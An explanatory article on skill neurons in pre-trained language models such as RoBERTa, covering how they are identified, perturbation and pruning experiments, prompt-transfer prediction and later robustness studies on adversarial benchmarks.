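# Xiaozhi Wang's skill neurons: pruning, transfer between tasks, robustness and later research

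## How skill neurons are defined and found

A skill neuron is a single unit inside a pre-trained language model whose activity correlates with the correct answer to a particular task. When a model sorts film reviews, one unit may be more active on favourable reviews than on hostile ones, and its activity alone may be enough to sort the reviews about as well as the whole model does. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) coined the term in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* for units they had found in RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters.

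Xiaozhi Wang was then a doctoral student at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Kaiyue Wen, also at Tsinghua, is an equal first author. Wang and colleagues presented the work in December 2022 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in Abu Dhabi. Wang has been an assistant professor at Tsinghua's Shenzhen graduate school since August 2025.

### Feed-forward neurons and soft prompts

RoBERTa is a Transformer. It reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, 12 in RoBERTa-base. In every layer an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. For a token with vector $x$ the feed-forward network computes

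$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xK^{\top} + b_1)V + b_2$$

where $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants that the model learns, and $f$ is a fixed non-linear function. A neuron is one hidden unit of this network: one row of $K$, its input weights, with the matching row of $V$, its output weights. Its activation is the number that comes out of $f$ for that row. The larger the activation, the more of the neuron's output weights the network adds to the result.

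Feed-forward networks hold about two-thirds of a Transformer's parameters, and there was already evidence that their neurons respond to recognisable patterns in text. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model and showed human annotators the texts that activated each one most. The annotators found at least one repeated pattern for every neuron, such as passages about television shows or phrases that end in a range of times. Wang and colleagues looked for neurons that encode something more abstract than a text pattern, the ability to do a task.

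They used prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) had proposed in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* as an efficient way to adapt a model. It puts a soft prompt in front of the input, made of vectors that can take any value instead of words. Training adjusts these vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model, a soft prompt of five tokens has only 20,480 trainable numbers.

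RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words in pre-training, so Wang and colleagues turned each task into a blank to fill. The model receives a masked slot, 127 soft prompt tokens and then the sentence. For sentiment classification, it is trained to fill the slot with "Positive" or "Negative". Each soft prompt token enters the model as the same vector for every sentence, but attention mixes in information from the sentence, so a neuron's activation at that token differs between sentences. The search for skill neurons uses these differences.

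### From activations to a ranking

Take a task with two labels, 1 and 0. After tuning a soft prompt, Wang and colleagues run the training set through the model and average each neuron's activation at each prompt token. For neuron $N$ and prompt token $p$ this gives the baseline activation:

$$a_{\mathrm{bsl}}(N,p) = \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{train}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\mathrm{train}}} a(N,p,x)$$

On a separate validation set, an activation above the baseline counts as a prediction of label 1, and any other activation counts as a prediction of label 0. $\mathrm{Acc}(N,p)$ is the share of validation examples for which the prediction is correct.

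A neuron that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right, since one can simply reverse its votes. The predictivity of the neuron at that token is therefore

$$\mathrm{Pred}(N,p) = \max\big(\mathrm{Acc}(N,p),\ 1-\mathrm{Acc}(N,p)\big)$$

which never drops below one half. Each neuron now has 127 scores, one for each prompt token, and keeps only the best. Because a single training run might throw up a lucky neuron, Wang and colleagues train five prompts $P_1,\dots,P_5$ from different random starts and average the five best scores:

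$$\mathrm{Pred}(N) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\ \max_{p \in P_i} \mathrm{Pred}(N,p)$$

Finally, they rank all neurons by this number and call the top ones skill neurons. There is no fixed cut-off, so how many they use depends on the experiment.

An invented case makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose that at one prompt token a neuron's activations on four training reviews are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The baseline is 0.5. Five validation reviews follow:

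| Review | True label | Activation | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm, funny film" | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| "I would happily see it again" | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| "The cast is superb" | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Two hours I want back" | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "Dull from the first scene" | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Four of the five votes are right, so Acc and the predictivity at this token are both 0.8. If all five votes had been reversed, Acc would have been 0.2, but the predictivity would still have been 0.8. If no other prompt token has a higher predictivity, the neuron's score for this run is 0.8. If its scores in the other four runs are 1.0, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, its overall predictivity is the average of all five, 0.84.

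In preliminary experiments on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, scores were much lower when Wang and colleagues averaged over prompt tokens instead of taking the best one, and also when they ignored the reversed neurons. Earlier searches for selective neurons used the average or maximum activation over the input words. On IMDB film reviews, these methods found hardly any highly predictive neurons. Wang and colleagues leave open why soft prompts do so much better. They also considered disturbing each neuron in turn to see what goes wrong, the most direct test of importance, but rejected this because it would take too much computation to do for every neuron.

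Tasks with three labels need an extra step, since a threshold can only split examples in two. MNLI is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Wang and colleagues split it into two subtasks, entailment against contradiction and neutral against the other two labels. They rank neurons separately for each subtask, using soft prompts tuned on the full three-label task. They then take equal numbers from each ranking, so the top 100 skill neurons for MNLI include 50 from each. The team's published code, *Skill Neuron*, balances the two labels within each subtask.

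### Seven tasks on RoBERTa-base

The experiments cover sentiment analysis (SST-2, IMDB and Tweet), natural language inference (MNLI and QNLI) and topic classification (AG News and DBpedia). Tweet contains posts from Twitter, and in QNLI the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Its last two columns come from a control experiment with random soft prompts, first in the pre-trained model and then in a model with random weights.

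| Task | Prompt tuning, whole model | Top neuron | Top neuron, random prompt | Top neuron, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 |
| Tweet (3 labels) | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| MNLI (3 labels) | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 |

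On five of the seven tasks, one neuron and a threshold come within half a point of the whole prompt-tuned model. The method clearly fails on Tweet, where it falls 14 points short and where results also varied most between training runs. For Tweet and MNLI, "top neuron" means two neurons, the best from each subtask, and a small logistic regression trained on their activations chooses among the three labels.

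The topic classification results deserve less weight than their high accuracies suggest. Wang and colleagues used only two of AG News's four topics (business and sports) and two of DBpedia's fourteen (companies and athletes). Companies and athletes are easy to tell apart, and even with random prompts, some neurons distinguish them with 98.8% accuracy.

The neurons are compared with a prompt-tuned RoBERTa-base, which is a modest standard because Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning matches ordinary fine-tuning only in models with billions of parameters. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the search on the same model and raised its prompt-tuned accuracy on QNLI to 90.4%. The predictivity of their best RoBERTa neurons still largely matched the model's accuracy, so the original result probably did not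 depend on a weak comparison.

To check whether a sentiment neuron merely detects words like "awful", Wang and colleagues looked at the vocabulary most closely tied to the top SST-2 neuron and judged that it carried no sentiment. That judgement is generous, because the words whose embeddings are least similar to the neuron's weights include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", which a hostile reviewer might use. Their other check is more convincing. They replaced the answer words "Positive" and "Negative" with random words, tuned new prompts and ranked the neurons again. The rankings barely changed, with an average Spearman correlation (a measure from -1 to 1 of how far two rankings agree) of 0.87, so the neurons don't depend on which answer word the model has to produce.

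### Disturbing the neurons

A neuron can track the right answer without the model using it. To test whether RoBERTa relies on its skill neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to their activations, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and measured the prompt-tuned model's accuracy. They perturbed more and more neurons, starting from the top of the ranking, and then did the same with neurons in random order. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell faster when they perturbed skill neurons.

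This seemed to contradict a well-known result. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had switched off units in three image-recognition networks and found that the selective ones mattered no more than the rest. In their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the more selective units even mattered less (a correlation of -0.428). They measured selectivity with an index,

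$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

in which $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean on all the others.

Wang and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the selectivity index. When they disturbed RoBERTa's neurons in order of this index, the damage was no greater than with random neurons, as Morcos and colleagues had reported. When they used the order of predictivity instead, the damage was greater than with random neurons on every task. The two measures can rank neurons very differently. For example, a neuron with an activation of 10 on one positive review in twenty and 0 on every other review would have a perfect index of 1, but it would classify only 52.5% of reviews correctly if half were positive and half negative. A neuron with an activation always close to 0.50 on positive reviews and 0.46 on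 negative ones would have an index of about 0.04, but it would classify almost every review correctly.

The index can't be the whole explanation, though. Morcos and colleagues repeated their tests with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation gives about the class and would detect the second neuron above. It was also generally a poor guide to importance, and Wang and colleagues did not try it on RoBERTa. Part of the difference may come from the number of classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Such losses barely change an average over 365 classes, but they would be noticeable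 in an average over two or three.

Neither kind of test can show whether a network needs such neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that removing a unit only measures its importance to a network that had that unit throughout training. They instead trained image networks with a penalty on selective units, which in one network cut average selectivity by a factor of about 20 while accuracy fell by about 2%. None of the studies in this group ran that experiment on a language model. The noise test supports the narrower claim that RoBERTa, as trained, depends more on its skill neurons than on other neurons.

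### Pre-training or prompt tuning

Prompt tuning does not change any neuron's weights, so in one sense the skill neurons must date from pre-training. But a tuned prompt could still be steering information about the label into neurons that otherwise have nothing to do with the task. The last two columns of the table address this possibility. With random, untuned prompts, the best SST-2 neuron reaches 78.1% accuracy in the pre-trained model, against 52.8% in the model with random weights. Prompts written in ordinary words by people gave 83.3%. The model with random weights also shows roughly how far above 50% the best of thousands of neurons at 127 tokens can score by luck.

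The pattern varies by task. On the topic tasks, nearly all the predictivity is present before tuning. On MNLI, random prompts yield only 39.8%, slightly above the one-in-three chance level, and tuning the prompt raises this to 74.7%. On Tweet, the pre-trained model does no better than the untrained one, which scored 48.3% in all five trials, probably because the classifier always gave the most common label.

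As a second line of evidence, Wang and colleagues adapted RoBERTa with two other methods. Adapter tuning trains small extra modules inserted into the layers, and BitFit trains only the constants, such as $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the formula above. Neither method changes the neurons' weights or uses a soft prompt. Adding noise to the neurons that prompt tuning had identified still reduced these models' performance more than adding noise to random neurons, which is hard to explain if the prompts had created the skill neurons.

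*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, including Wang, found similar evidence in T5 and Google's Switch Transformer. They scored neurons without any tuning, using each neuron's highest activation on the input text. The best neurons in the pre-trained models were far more predictive than the best in randomly initialised copies. The Switch Transformer's pre-training data did not contain the test tasks, so its result cannot be explained by training on them. Zhang and colleagues also tracked neurons during pre-training and found that their individual functions stabilised only after about 75% of the training steps.

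Wang and colleagues acknowledge the narrow scope of their experiments, which used only RoBERTa-base and English datasets and examined only feed-forward neurons, not attention heads. The method is also restricted to classification tasks, because predictivity compares a neuron's prediction with a label, and a summary or translation has no such label. Ackermann and Ohmer have since found skill neurons in T5's encoder, and *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (2025) extends the search by correlating activations with other measures, on tasks that include arithmetic.

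## Pruning a model down to its skill neurons

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. If a task depends mostly on a few neurons, many of the others should be removable. Wang and colleagues tested this as the first of two practical uses for skill neurons. In the top nine of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers, they kept the 2% of neurons with the highest predictivity for the task and fixed the other 98% at their baseline activations, the averages over the training set. They left attention and the bottom three layers unchanged. They don't say why they chose nine layers, though they had found that neuron rankings differ more between tasks in the higher layers.

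### Replacing a neuron with a constant

Let $S$ be the neurons that stay active and $F$ the frozen ones, each with a fixed activation $c_i$. If $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $V_i$ its output weights, the feed-forward formula becomes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i \in S} a_i(x)\,V_i + \Big(b_2 + \sum_{i \in F} c_i V_i\Big)$$

The expression inside the large brackets does not depend on the input, so one can compute it once, store it in place of $b_2$ and delete the weights of every frozen neuron. The output is exactly the same as if those neurons were still there with their activations fixed at $c_i$.

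Setting the neurons to zero would save just as many weights, but it would also throw away their average contribution. The mean squared error from replacing an activation $a$ with a constant $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \big(\mathbb{E}[a]-c\big)^2$$

which is smallest when $c$ is the mean. Take the invented neuron from the previous section, with activations of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. Fixing it at its mean of 0.5 gives an error of 0.095, and fixing it at zero gives 0.345. With about 3,000 frozen neurons in each layer, zeroing could shift the layer's output far from anything the later layers met in training.

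A neuron has a separate baseline for each of the 127 prompt tokens but none for the words of the sentence. According to the documentation of the team's code, *Skill Neuron*, the pruning script accepts either one constant per neuron or one for each prompt token. The documentation doesn't explain how the per-token constants become a single bias or which constant applies at the words.

### Size and speed

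Each layer has 3,072 neurons, and each neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. The number of weights removed is therefore

$$9 \times 3{,}072 \times 0.98 \times (768 + 768) \approx 41.6 \text{ million}$$

Wang and colleagues report that the pruned model keeps 66.6% of its original parameters. This matches the RoBERTa-base size of 125 million parameters given by Yang, Moon and colleagues (2024) in *SKELETON*, because removing 41.6 million would leave 66.7%. The 2022 paper's appendix gives the size as 110 million, which would leave only 62%. The appendix figure is probably a mistake, since 110 million is the size of BERT-base, a similar but older model.

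| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change (points) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 89.3 | −2.5 | 1.34 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 87.6 | −4.0 | 1.34 |
| Tweet | 70.0 | 69.0 | −1.0 | 1.34 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 70.0 | −6.8 | 1.38 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 81.0 | −4.7 | 1.36 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 99.8 | +1.0 | 1.32 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.0 | −0.7 | 1.33 |

The speedup on a single CPU averages 1.34, which means each input takes about a quarter less time. The paper's text rounds this average up to "about 1.4".

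Freezing 98% of the neurons in most layers makes the model less than twice as fast. About 40 million of the model's weights are word embeddings, mostly a lookup table that takes little time to read. The 12 layers hold the other 85 million, with 28 million in attention and 57 million in the feed-forward networks. Pruning removes 41.6 million of the 85 million, so if time were proportional to weights, the model would run 1.96 times as fast. The real gain is smaller partly because attention also compares every token with every other token, and pruning neurons doesn't reduce that work. By the same count of weights, even deleting all the feed-forward networks would make the model only 3 times as fast.

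Prompt tokens also slow a model down, as Yang and colleagues point out. Adding 127 of them and the masked slot turns a 25-token sentence into a 153-token input. An ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa needs no soft prompt, so on short sentences it would probably run faster unpruned than the prompt-tuned model does after pruning.

### How much accuracy survives

Wang and colleagues say the pruned models generally perform "comparably" to the originals. That is fair for Tweet and DBpedia, and perhaps for SST-2, where the loss is close to the standard deviation between training runs (2.0 points), but it is too generous for the two inference tasks. The error rate on QNLI rises by a third, from 14.3% to 19.0%, and accuracy on MNLI falls by almost seven points. The error rate on IMDB rises by nearly half, although those runs also varied a lot. The paper does not explain the improvement on AG News.

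The team probably measured these losses after tuning the prompts again on the pruned models, since the paper describes the accuracies as those of "prompt tuning on pruned models". The code documentation makes this less certain, because the pruning script starts from an already trained prompt and further training of the pruned model is optional.

On five of the seven tasks, the pruned model does worse than the best neurons did on their own in the intact model. On QNLI, for example, one neuron and a threshold reached 86.0%, while the whole pruned network reached 81.0%. This is probably because a neuron's activation depends on its input, which earlier layers build with the help of neurons that pruning has frozen. A high predictivity score shows that information about the label reaches a neuron, but reveals little about which other neurons helped to get it there.

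The topic results add little support because each dataset has just two easily separated labels. Yang and colleagues kept all four AG News topics and removed 53 million weights from RoBERTa-base, more than 90% of its feed-forward weights, and accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 90.8%. If topic classification hardly needs the feed-forward networks, it is a poor test of which neurons to keep.

Each task also needs its own pruned model, whereas ordinary prompt tuning shares one model among all tasks. The extra storage could be small, because the surviving weights are unchanged copies of the originals. Pruned models could share about 82 million of them, and each task would add fewer than a million numbers for its skill neurons, biases and prompt, though Wang and colleagues don't describe such an arrangement. Finding the skill neurons is the greater burden, because it requires five rounds of prompt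 tuning for every new task.

### The missing random baseline

The biggest gap in the experiment is that nobody pruned the model to a random 2% of its neurons. The noise test had a random control, but the pruning table includes neither a random control nor another pruning method for comparison. Without a random control, there is no way to tell how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the choice of neurons and how much from the intact layers, the attention and a retuned prompt.

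The closest later experiment suggests this is a real worry. Yang and colleagues pruned half of the neurons in BERT-base and then retuned the prompt, on SST-2 and IMDB. Keeping the neurons with the largest activations, or those with the largest gradients (a measure of how sensitive the answer is to a neuron), worked no better than keeping randomly chosen ones. Only their own score, which multiplies the activation by the gradient, beat random choice. They did not test predictivity, so we don't know how it would compare.

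Yang and colleagues' method gives a rough idea of what more cautious pruning achieves, because it searches for the largest cut that lowers validation accuracy by no more than one point. On RoBERTa-base it removed 26 million weights for SST-2 and 31 million for IMDB. Test accuracy fell by 1.0 and 1.2 points, and the models ran 1.18 and 1.23 times as fast on a GPU. The skill-neuron models lost more accuracy and gained more speed on both tasks, but the prompts and hardware differ too much to say which method is better. Yang and colleagues' largest RoBERTa speedups, 1.39 and 1.53, came on tasks where the unpruned model was only 67% and 66% accurate, so it had less accuracy to lose.

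In larger models that generate text, choosing which neurons to prune by task does work better than pruning at random. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics and code versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was on the target task than on general questions and conversation, then deleted the lowest-scoring ones. At every level of pruning, this left a more accurate model than deleting random neurons. When they deleted the highest-scoring neurons instead, accuracy collapsed completely at about 10% pruning.

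Pruning still reduced accuracy considerably. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 94.5% of the school-level problems in GSM8K before pruning, 85.7% with a fifth of its feed-forward neurons removed and 57.9% with 35% removed. At 35%, it ran only 1.19 times as fast as before. Retraining with small add-on matrices brought accuracy back up to 73.8%. Almost every answer from the model at 35% also ended in endless repetition, often after a correct solution. RoBERTa tolerated much heavier pruning, perhaps because it only had to choose between two or three labels, while a model that writes out a solution must get a long series of tokens right.

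### Task-based pruning in 2026

Recent methods try to let one model switch between sets of neurons. *SEAP* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) prepares a separate pruning mask for each of five kinds of task: code, mathematics, common sense, reading and factual questions. A small classifier predicts the kind of task from the start of the model's processing and applies the matching mask. The method prunes attention heads as well as feed-forward neurons, and it does not require retraining the language model.

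One of SEAP's two scores multiplies the variance of an activation by the squared length of the associated weight vector. By the error formula above, this equals the mean squared error that freezing the neuron at its average would cause. It indicates the damage more directly than predictivity, which ignores a neuron's output weights. Oddly, SEAP as described sets the weights of pruned neurons to zero, so it also loses their average contribution.

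Liang and colleagues tested SEAP on Meta's LLaMA2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. With 20% pruned, the smaller model's average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests fell from 59.4% to 58.5%, and it ran 1.17 times as fast as the unpruned model. With 50% pruned, accuracy fell to 47.0% and the model ran 1.48 times as fast. FLAP, the stronger of the two rival methods on this model, scored 35.3% with the same amount pruned. The gap is about 12 points, so the paper's claim to beat its rivals by "over 20%" is relative. Guessing would score roughly 33%, so FLAP's model had lost nearly all its ability and SEAP's had lost almost half.

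Light pruning also does more damage than the multiple-choice results suggest. With 20% pruned, the same model's score dropped from 14.1% to 8.9% on GSM8K and from 23.2% to 16.6% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

Liang and colleagues drew their inspiration for SEAP from the neuroscience finding that different brain regions specialise in different functions, and they do not cite the skill-neuron paper. SelectInfer, a method from Paderborn University, does not cite it either. It builds on CoreInfer, a 2024 system that chooses active neurons separately for each prompt.

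*SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system designed to run language models on a small computer with 8 GB of memory. The system ranks neurons by total absolute activation, once for each task and once across tasks. In most layers, it loads 70% of the feed-forward neurons, starting with the top 30% for the task and filling the rest with the most active general ones. For each prompt, it computes only 40%, made up of the task's 30% and another 10% chosen based on the prompt. Ranking by total activation favours neurons that are always strongly active, including steady ones that the 2022 method could have replaced with a constant.

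The models were the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On the larger Llama, SelectInfer produced 9.85 tokens a second, compared with 6.41 for 4-bit quantization, a common method that stores each weight in four bits. SelectInfer reduced peak memory from 6.88 to 5.97 GB, while quantization needed 3.03 GB. Kabakibo and colleagues describe the accuracy of the two as comparable, but their results show a gap on German-to-English translation. SelectInfer scored 25.7 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of similarity to human translations, and the quantized model scored 37.6. Loading the same 70% of neurons and computing all of them gave 34.9, so skipping computation caused much of the loss. They give no accuracy for the complete, unquantized models.

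They did include a random control, running CoreInfer on either a selected or a random 70% of neurons. On SQuADv2, a set of reading questions, the larger Llama answered 11.6% correctly with selected neurons and 0.3% with random ones. Qwen was far less sensitive to the choice of neurons, scoring 35.7% with selected neurons and 29.7% with random ones. Both scores were higher than the full SelectInfer system's 24.3%.

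The evidence that SelectInfer's neurons are specific to tasks is weaker than it looks. Kabakibo and colleagues took the 40% most active neurons and found an overlap of 58.6% to 69.5% between batches of prompts from the same task, against 24% to 26% between tasks. They never define overlap, and the overlap expected by chance depends on the definition. Two random sets of 400 neurons from a layer of 1,000 would share about 160, which is 40% of either set but 25% of the 640 neurons that appear in at least one. The overlap between tasks is therefore either at chance or well below it, which would be strange for tasks that all depend on the same language abilities.

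It also conflicts with another result in the same paper. Kabakibo and colleagues report that the 40% most active neurons for question answering, summarisation and translation overlap by 68% to 72% between tasks, in what appears to be the same measurement. A different definition of overlap would not explain the conflict, because neurons that make up 70% of each set would still make up 54% of the two sets combined. If the higher figures are right, the most active neurons overlap about as much between tasks as within one. Some task-specific pattern may still exist, because the within-task figures come from batches of only ten prompts, so they are noisier and probably lower than they would be with more data.

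## Transfer between tasks and resistance to adversarial text

Wang and colleagues also tried using skill neurons to predict which tasks can share a soft prompt. This builds on an earlier paper from the same group, *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which studied whether a prompt trained for one task also works on another. Xiaozhi Wang, who shares first authorship with Yusheng Su, came up with the idea, and the paper appeared at the NAACL conference in 2022. The group hoped that reusing old prompts would save time, because prompt tuning takes much longer than ordinary fine-tuning even though it trains very few parameters.

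Su and colleagues tuned 100-token prompts for 17 tasks of six types on T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, and for 13 of those tasks on RoBERTa-large, which has 330 million and can't write free text. They then tried each prompt on the other tasks without further training. Prompts generally transferred well within a type, and some even beat the target task's own prompt, especially when the source task had more training data. Between types, they often did no better than random prompts. Using numbers as the answers for every task on RoBERTa-base generally did not improve transfer between types, so differences in answer words, such as "positive" for sentiment and "yes" for inference, don't seem to explain the poor results.

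A borrowed prompt can also serve as a starting point for training. On T5-XXL, this never slowed training, and on SST-2 it made training about 50 times as fast. On RoBERTa-large, the gains were small, and five of the 13 tasks took longer to train than from a random start. Su and colleagues also moved prompts from RoBERTa-large to T5-XXL with a small network that converts one model's prompt vectors into the other's. After the converter was trained on MNLI, its prompts reached 88.2% accuracy on SNLI, another inference task, compared with 93.4% for a prompt tuned on T5-XXL itself. On IMDB reviews, they reached 49.7%, no better than guessing.

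### Measuring the overlap between two prompts

To find out what decides whether a prompt transfers, Su and colleagues compared several measures of similarity between prompts. The most successful was the overlapping rate of activated neurons (ON). They run the model on a prompt with no sentence after it and record which feed-forward neurons have a positive activation at the position where the model produces its answer. This gives a vector $s$ with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. ON is the cosine similarity of two such vectors:

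$$\mathrm{ON}(P_1,P_2)=\frac{s_1\cdot s_2}{\lVert s_1\rVert\,\lVert s_2\rVert}=\frac{n_{12}}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of neurons that each prompt activates, and $n_{12}$ is the number that both activate. In a hypothetical model with eight neurons, prompt A gives (1,1,0,1,0,0,1,0) and prompt B gives (1,0,0,1,0,1,1,0). Each activates four neurons and they share three, so their ON is 3/4, or 0.75. Prompt C gives (0,1,1,0,1,0,0,1), which shares only one activated neuron with A, so the ON of A and C is 0.25.

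The main results use only the top three layers, where activation patterns differ most between tasks. On RoBERTa-large, ON between two prompts averaged 0.39 when they were trained on the same task from different random starts, 0.28 when they were trained on different tasks of the same type, and 0.21 when they were trained on tasks of different types.

For each target task, Su and colleagues ranked the source prompts by ON and by how well they performed on the task, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The table compares ON with the best measure that doesn't use neurons, the average cosine similarity between the prompts' vectors.

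| Model | ON, top three layers | Similarity of prompt vectors |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.648 | 0.517 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.497 | 0.447 |
| T5-small | 0.525 | 0.371 |
| T5-base | 0.491 | 0.424 |
| T5-XXL | 0.369 | 0.335 |

ON is ahead on every model, but only slightly on the two largest. On RoBERTa-large, its lead comes entirely from the six sentiment tasks, where it averages 0.71 against 0.38 for the prompt vectors. On the other seven tasks ON is behind, at about 0.32 against 0.50.

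Su and colleagues suspect that ON does worse in larger models because those models are more redundant, so two prompts can activate different neurons that do the same job. As a preliminary remedy, they trained three prompts per task and counted a neuron as active only if all three activated it. This raised the correlation on T5-XXL from 0.369 to 0.463. The improvement fits their explanation, but it would also appear if the intersection merely removed random variation between training runs. The similarity of prompt vectors also predicts transfer less well on RoBERTa-large than on RoBERTa-base, and less well on T5-XXL than on T5-base. Since that measure doesn't use neuron activations, redundant neurons may not fully explain why ON does worse in larger models.

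### Counting only the skill neurons

In their 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues argued that ON is noisy because it includes neurons unrelated to the task. They recalculated ON using only the top 20% of neurons by predictivity for the target task. Across their seven tasks on RoBERTa-base, ON's average correlation with actual transfer rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

The gain of 0.18 is sizeable, but the test was small. With seven tasks, each target has only six others to rank as sources. Swapping two adjacent tasks in a ranking of six lowers a perfect correlation by about 0.06, so the gain is equivalent to roughly three such swaps per ranking. The paper reports no error bars for either figure and no test of the refinement on a larger model, where plain ON works worst.

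Some of the gain may come from the choice of layers. Wang and colleagues describe the original measure as counting all neurons, although Su and colleagues' main figures use only the top three layers. On RoBERTa-base, that restriction alone raised the correlation from 0.581 to 0.648. Highly predictive neurons tend to be in the upper layers, so keeping the top 20% probably also removes many lower-layer neurons. A comparison with ON in the top layers would have separated the effect of selecting neurons from the effect of selecting layers.

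The refined measure also seems to have little practical use. Su and colleagues imagined a "prompt warehouse" from which a user could fetch the prompt of a similar task. But ON requires a trained prompt for the new task, and ranking that task's skill neurons requires five, while the purpose of borrowing a prompt was to avoid this training. A user with labelled examples could instead test each stored prompt on them, as Su and colleagues did when choosing starting points for training. The correlation is more useful as evidence about how prompts work, because it suggests that prompts transfer when they rely on the same task-relevant neurons.

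Wang and colleagues also ranked the neurons in each layer by how well they predicted each task, and found that the rankings agreed more closely for tasks of the same type. Adding noise to the neurons that ranked highest for film reviews (SST-2 or IMDB) reduced accuracy on Tweet much more than adding noise to random neurons. Noise in the top neurons for tasks of a different type generally had less effect.

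Ackermann and Ohmer found the same grouping in both RoBERTa-base and T5-base, using a partly different set of tasks that added paraphrase detection and ethical judgement. *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2025) reports that in larger language models, overlap between the neurons specific to each task is strongly associated with generalisation across those tasks.

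### Skill neurons under attack

Ackermann and Ohmer, at the University of Osnabrück, claimed that skill neurons are related to robustness; Wang's paper did not test this. They examined whether prompt-tuned models withstand adversarial text and whether the neurons that are predictive on ordinary text stay predictive on it.

Their adversarial examples came from AdvGLUE, a benchmark that Boxin Wang, Xu and colleagues built by applying 14 attack methods to standard language tasks (*Adversarial GLUE*, 2021). Some attacks swap words for synonyms or introduce typing errors, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Others rephrase the sentence or add a meaningless web link. The team discarded around 90% of the automatically generated examples because they changed the meaning or confused human readers.

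Ackermann and Ohmer used five prompts, one from Su and colleagues' published collection and four of their own, for each of eight ordinary datasets. They then tested the prompts for QQP (whether two questions mean the same), QNLI and SST-2 on the adversarial versions of those tasks in AdvGLUE, without retraining. The labels of AdvGLUE's main test sets are secret, so Ackermann and Ohmer had to use the much smaller validation sets. In the table, accuracies are in per cent, and the validation set sizes come from Hugging Face's *Adversarial GLUE* page.

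| Task | Adversarial examples | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, ordinary | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 78 | 87.1 | 37.2 | 88.7 | 59.2 |
| QNLI | 148 | 90.4 | 45.1 | 92.4 | 60.1 |
| SST-2 | 148 | 98.7 | 45.3 | 94.0 | 45.4 |

The 98.7% for RoBERTa on SST-2 is probably an error, since Su and colleagues got 93.8% from the same model with the same tuning settings. Both models have low adversarial scores, and the paper's description of T5 as "slightly more robust" if anything overstates the difference. The two models are level on SST-2. On QQP, 59% of the adversarial examples have the same label, so always giving that answer would match T5's score. T5 clearly beats guessing only on QNLI, where the labels are balanced. Its score there, 60.1% on 148 examples, is about two and a half standard errors above 50%.

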